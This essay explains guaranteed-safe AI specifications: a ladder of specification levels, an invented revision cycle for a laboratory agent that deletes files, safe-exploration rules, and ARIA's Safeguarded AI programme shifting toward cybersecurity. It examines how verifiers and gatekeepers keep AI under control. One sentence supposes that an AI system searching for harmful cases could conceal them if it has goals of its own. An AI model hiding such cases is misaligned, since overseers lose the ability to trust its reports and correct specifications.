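Nobody can yet write a specification for safe persuasion, so advocates of guaranteed safe AI want designers to start with a rule that a program can check, use AI to find cases the rule gets wrong, and revise it.

### A ladder of specifications

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0 to level 7 by how much safety each would provide if designers managed to build it. The table gives an invented example of each level for the laboratory agent. Its last column separates coverage (how many kinds of harm a specification addresses) from rigour (how exactly someone can check it), a distinction Dalrymple and colleagues do not draw.

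| Level | Specification | Example | Change from the level below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent deletes whatever it chooses | |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | People look through the agent's deletions and object to bad ones | More coverage |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an opaque AI model | "Delete nothing that anyone will need" | Slightly more rigour, because the rule is in writing |
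| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | "Delete only files in the scratch folder" | Much more rigour, less coverage |
| 4 | Formal logic in which neural networks represent some human concepts | "Delete a file only if the network puts the chance that someone needs it below 1 in 1,000" | More coverage, less rigour |
| 5 | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit | A definition of "needed" built from dozens of audited conditions | More rigour |
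| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety | A definition of every way in which lost data can hurt someone | More coverage |
| 7 | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | All of this, plus which experiments most deserve the disk space | More coverage, extending beyond safety |

Level 3 is the first level that a program can check exactly, but it has less coverage than level 2. "Delete nothing that anyone will need" protects every needed file, but no program can prove that a deletion complies. A program can easily check that a deleted file was in the scratch folder, but a rule allowing any deletion there doesn't protect the measurements a colleague keeps in that folder. Level 4 recovers some coverage, but a proof then shows only that the network's estimate is below the limit. A capable planner might find files that the network is wrong about.

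The levels also do not measure usefulness. A ban on all deletions is a level 3 specification, and so is a carefully worded rule that permits most harmless deletions. Revising a rule can therefore make it much more useful without changing its level.

### One revision cycle

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis treats specifications much as programmers treat software. A version-control system stores the specification and the world model, AI models propose changes, and people review each one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two of them differ. As AI takes over the search for proofs, specification errors become a larger share of what can still go wrong, so Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

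Suppose the laboratory begins with the rule "delete a file only if nobody has opened it for 90 days". An AI system searches for a harmful deletion that the rule permits and finds last spring's measurements, which nobody has opened for 200 days and which have no other copy. It also searches for a harmless deletion that the rule forbids and finds a temporary file that the agent wrote an hour ago. The laboratory's data manager confirms that the first deletion would be harmful and the second harmless.

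The AI system then proposes two replacements. Rule A permits deleting any file that has a second copy in the archive or that the agent created. Rule B permits deleting any file that a saved script can recreate. Both give the right answer in the first two cases, so the system looks for cases where they disagree.

| File | Rule A | Rule B | Data manager's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's simulation output, with no copy, which a script can recreate in three hours | Forbid | Permit | Permit |
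| Old measurements with a copy in the archive | Permit | Forbid | Permit |
| The agent's only record of readings from a live instrument | Permit | Forbid | Forbid |

Both rules conflict with the decisions, which suggest a third: permit the deletion if the archive has a copy of the file or a saved script can recreate it. A program confirms that this rule gives the right answer in all five cases, and the verifier checks the agent's plans against the rule.

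Looking for files on which rules A and B differ saves the manager's time. If they differ on 1% of files, a random sample of 100 would contain about one informative case.

The next search might find a flaw in the world model instead of in the rule. Suppose the model updates its list of archive copies only at night. The agent could delete a file in the afternoon because the archive holds a copy, then delete that copy because the list still shows the original. Updating the list after every deletion would help, but rewording the rule would not.

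How well the cycle works depends on how thorough the search is. A program can exhaustively compare two formal rules if the model distinguishes only a limited number of files. Finding a harmful deletion is harder because no program has a definition of "harmful" to search with. The AI system has to guess which cases a person would object to. It may miss some of these cases or, if it has goals of its own, conceal them.

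### Starting strict or starting loose

Designers can start with a strict rule and loosen it as they learn which actions are harmless. SafeOpt, an algorithm for safe exploration, works this way. It starts from a few settings known to be safe and assumes a limit on how quickly danger can increase between neighbouring settings.

Suppose the laboratory agent may heat a reaction vessel as long as the pressure does not exceed 10 bar, and the pressure changes by at most 0.1 bar per degree. At 60°C the pressure is 6 bar, so every temperature up to 100°C is safe. The agent heats the vessel to 100°C and measures 8 bar, which extends the permitted range to 120°C. The full algorithm also allows for noisy measurements by assuming the worst plausible reading.

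An agent that explores like this may never reach some safe settings. If dangerous temperatures lie between the permitted range and a useful temperature, the agent cannot cross them. The method also needs a reliable measure of similarity, as do the learning agents of Plaut and colleagues. Files have no obvious equivalent of degrees, because two files can have the same size, age and folder even though only one of them has a copy.

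Designers can instead start with a loose rule and tighten it after failures. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of file operation, ten of them harmful, and the agent wants to perform each kind once a week. Under the strict approach, the agent must wait for the data manager to approve each kind, and the manager reviews 20 a week. The reviews take 50 weeks and the average harmless kind waits about 25, so the agent is wrongly blocked roughly 25,000 times. Under the loose approach, the agent may perform each kind until people notice that it causes harm and forbid it. Ten harms occur if they notice at once, and about 120 if they take 12 weeks.

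Starting with a loose rule is probably better if a backup can undo each of those harms within minutes. But if one of the ten operations destroys the only copy of ten years of measurements, tightening the rule afterwards won't recover them. Designers can combine the approaches by starting with loose rules for reversible operations and strict rules for the rest.

Widening a rule can also cause harm, because any approval may be a mistake. Complaints will tend to loosen a rule, because people know when it has stopped their work, while someone who loses a file may not notice for years.

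Tightening a specification is much safer when the failures happen in a test. In May 2026, Ammann's programme invited teams to build security software in eight-week cycles. Each team spends six weeks writing software and proving that it meets a stated specification. Independent attackers, who can watch the development throughout, then spend a week trying to break it. In the eighth week, the team studies the attackers' report and chooses its next target. The programme uses attackers because a specification can be incomplete and the assumptions behind a proof can be false.

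This works because an attack on a test copy of a firewall harms nobody. A specification for medical advice is harder to test this way, since simulated patients may not misunderstand advice the way real patients do.

### Whether the revisions come to an end

The cycle must end if the list of candidate rules is finite. Whenever two candidates disagree about a case, the person's decision eliminates at least one of them, so a list of N candidates needs at most N − 1 decisions. If each decision eliminates half the list, ten decisions are enough for 1,024 candidates. The surviving rule is right only if the list contained a right one and the person decided every case correctly. In the laboratory example, neither of the two original candidates was right.

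The number of decisions depends on how complicated the right rule might be. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether it has a copy, describe each file, making 1,024 kinds of file. If any combination of kinds might be harmless to delete, a person has to decide all 1,024. But suppose the right rule only requires certain facts to hold, and the designers already know one file that the agent may delete. They can then settle the rule in ten decisions by changing one fact about that file at a time and asking whether deleting the file would still be harmless.

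In open-ended work, new facts keep becoming relevant. If the laboratory starts synchronising its disk with a partner's, deleting a file may also delete the partner's copy. This eleventh fact doubles the number of kinds of file to 2,048, and some earlier decisions may no longer be right. A general-purpose assistant encounters new software, laws and requests all the time, so the list of facts is never final.

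Revision can still be worthwhile if new kinds of cases become rare. The Good–Turing method estimates the share of future cases that will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of cases seen. If 300 kinds of request have appeared exactly once among 10,000 requests, about 3% of future requests will be of a new kind. A gatekeeper could send these unfamiliar requests to a person. The estimate assumes that future requests resemble past ones, so it fails if the work changes or an AI system deliberately looks for unfamiliar cases.

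### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The data manager could decide the five cases because the laboratory had put one person in charge of its data. For a system that affects many people, somebody also has to choose the numerical limit on risk. Dalrymple's thesis gives this example of a specification:

P(someone is harmed if the AI acts but would not have been if it did nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The mathematics does not determine the figure of one in 10,000. If 10,000 separate deployments each came just under the limit, about one would be expected to harm someone. The formula also counts an accident that harms one person the same as one that harms a million. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a societal risk curve, which avoids this by setting a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size. They say collective deliberation should ideally determine such criteria.

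The 2024 thesis gave this task to a "sociotechnical gate", in which groups of affected people would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide whether each new system should go ahead. ARIA later offered £3.4 million for research on such questions and funded six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy. Ammann's 2026 thesis still lists combining preferences as an open challenge, particularly when nobody fully knows what the people affected want.

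Both theses mention quantitative bargaining solutions as one approach. The best-known, from the mathematician John Nash, multiplies together what each party would gain compared with having no agreement, and picks the option with the largest product. Suppose two groups in the laboratory must agree on a limit before anyone may use the agent. The invented figures are the hours of work each group would save per month, minus time lost to missing data.

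| Limit on the chance that a deletion destroys needed data | Simulation group | Measurement group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 2 | 10 | 12 | 20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 20 |

The loosest limit, which gives nearly all the benefit to the simulation group, ranks first when the hours are added up, while the middle limit ranks first under Nash's product. Choosing how to combine preferences is therefore also a decision about fairness, and people have to make it before the calculation can help them.

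Bargaining also leaves out anyone who does not take part. The laboratory can consult both of its groups, but a company that runs a general-purpose assistant cannot consult everyone who might read a message the assistant wrote. Ammann's stated goal is for specifications to reflect something "defensibly close" to what the affected public would endorse on reflection, but nobody has yet defined a test for whether a specification meets it.

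### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice has narrowed since it began. In 2024 Dalrymple set out to show that a gatekeeper workflow could be a "viable, universal solution" for safeguarding many valuable uses of AI. From the start, though, the planned demonstration needed only one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials, in which AI would outperform existing methods under a quantitative guarantee. Dalrymple looked for domains with settled science and predictable behaviour.

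He hoped that success would persuade governments and companies to use the most powerful AI only under such guarantees until the world could defend itself against rogue AI systems. In his model, they might agree if the restriction lasted less than 15 years and systems with guarantees delivered more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI during that time. By that standard, a specification could be useful enough even if it blocked most useful work.

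In November 2025, the programme dropped its plan to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which would have adapted advanced AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that a verifier could check. ARIA decided to broaden its tools for modelling and proof instead. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that AI would soon gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help, and that he would probably have rejected every applicant.

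Ammann's programme then dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications. The round was meant to demonstrate a way of deploying AI with far less risk than a general-purpose chat service. According to the programme, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Projects already under way continued, including one that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical supply chain and built mathematical models of its processes.

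Ammann took over as director, and the revised thesis of May 2026 confirmed the move to tools and cybersecurity. As an agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely, the programme turned to making society more resilient. In scientific fields such as climate and epidemiology, the thesis aims for models that people can audit, not "certified autonomy". It adds that verifiers in these fields may have to check whether a model is consistent instead of whether it is correct. A consistent model can still be wrong about the world, so consistency alone would not support the guarantee that a research agent's gatekeeper needs.

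There is a good case for starting with cybersecurity. The programme's £20 million call for proposals covers attacks that consist only of "sending bits through wires". Designers can in principle describe every way such an attack can reach a system, so they need no model of human behaviour. AI has also greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. Human experts spent about 27 person-years verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes how a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite the compression library zlib and prove that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The same tools could later be used on power grids, medical devices and other possible applications the programme lists.

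The change also looks like a retreat from general tasks. ARIA cancelled the part of the programme meant to produce a general-purpose workflow, and the new thesis no longer aims to show that gatekeepers can be a universal solution. Even within cybersecurity, the call excludes deception of users, badly configured systems and tampering with suppliers. It cites an estimate that attacks involving none of these account for only 30 to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks. Ammann acknowledges that getting specifications right for a real system "remains genuinely hard", and compression is an unusually easy case because one sentence is enough to state what the program must preserve.

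ARIA made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the politics of AI. It did not report that anyone had tried and failed to write specifications for broader tasks, so the change is little evidence that such specifications are impossible. Verifying a firewall would not do much to show that they are possible either, because a firewall's specification does not have to define harm to people. The programme ends in late 2027 and now has no project designed to determine whether such specifications can be written for general-purpose assistants.

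Results from the cybersecurity projects are not yet available either. ARIA had planned to start the first ones on 1 September 2026, but in mid-November it was still promising on its funding page to name the successful teams "in the coming months". Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists a further round of applications, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks several of the programme's theory projects as closed, but they were meant to develop languages for writing models and specifications, not to test a specification on open-ended work.
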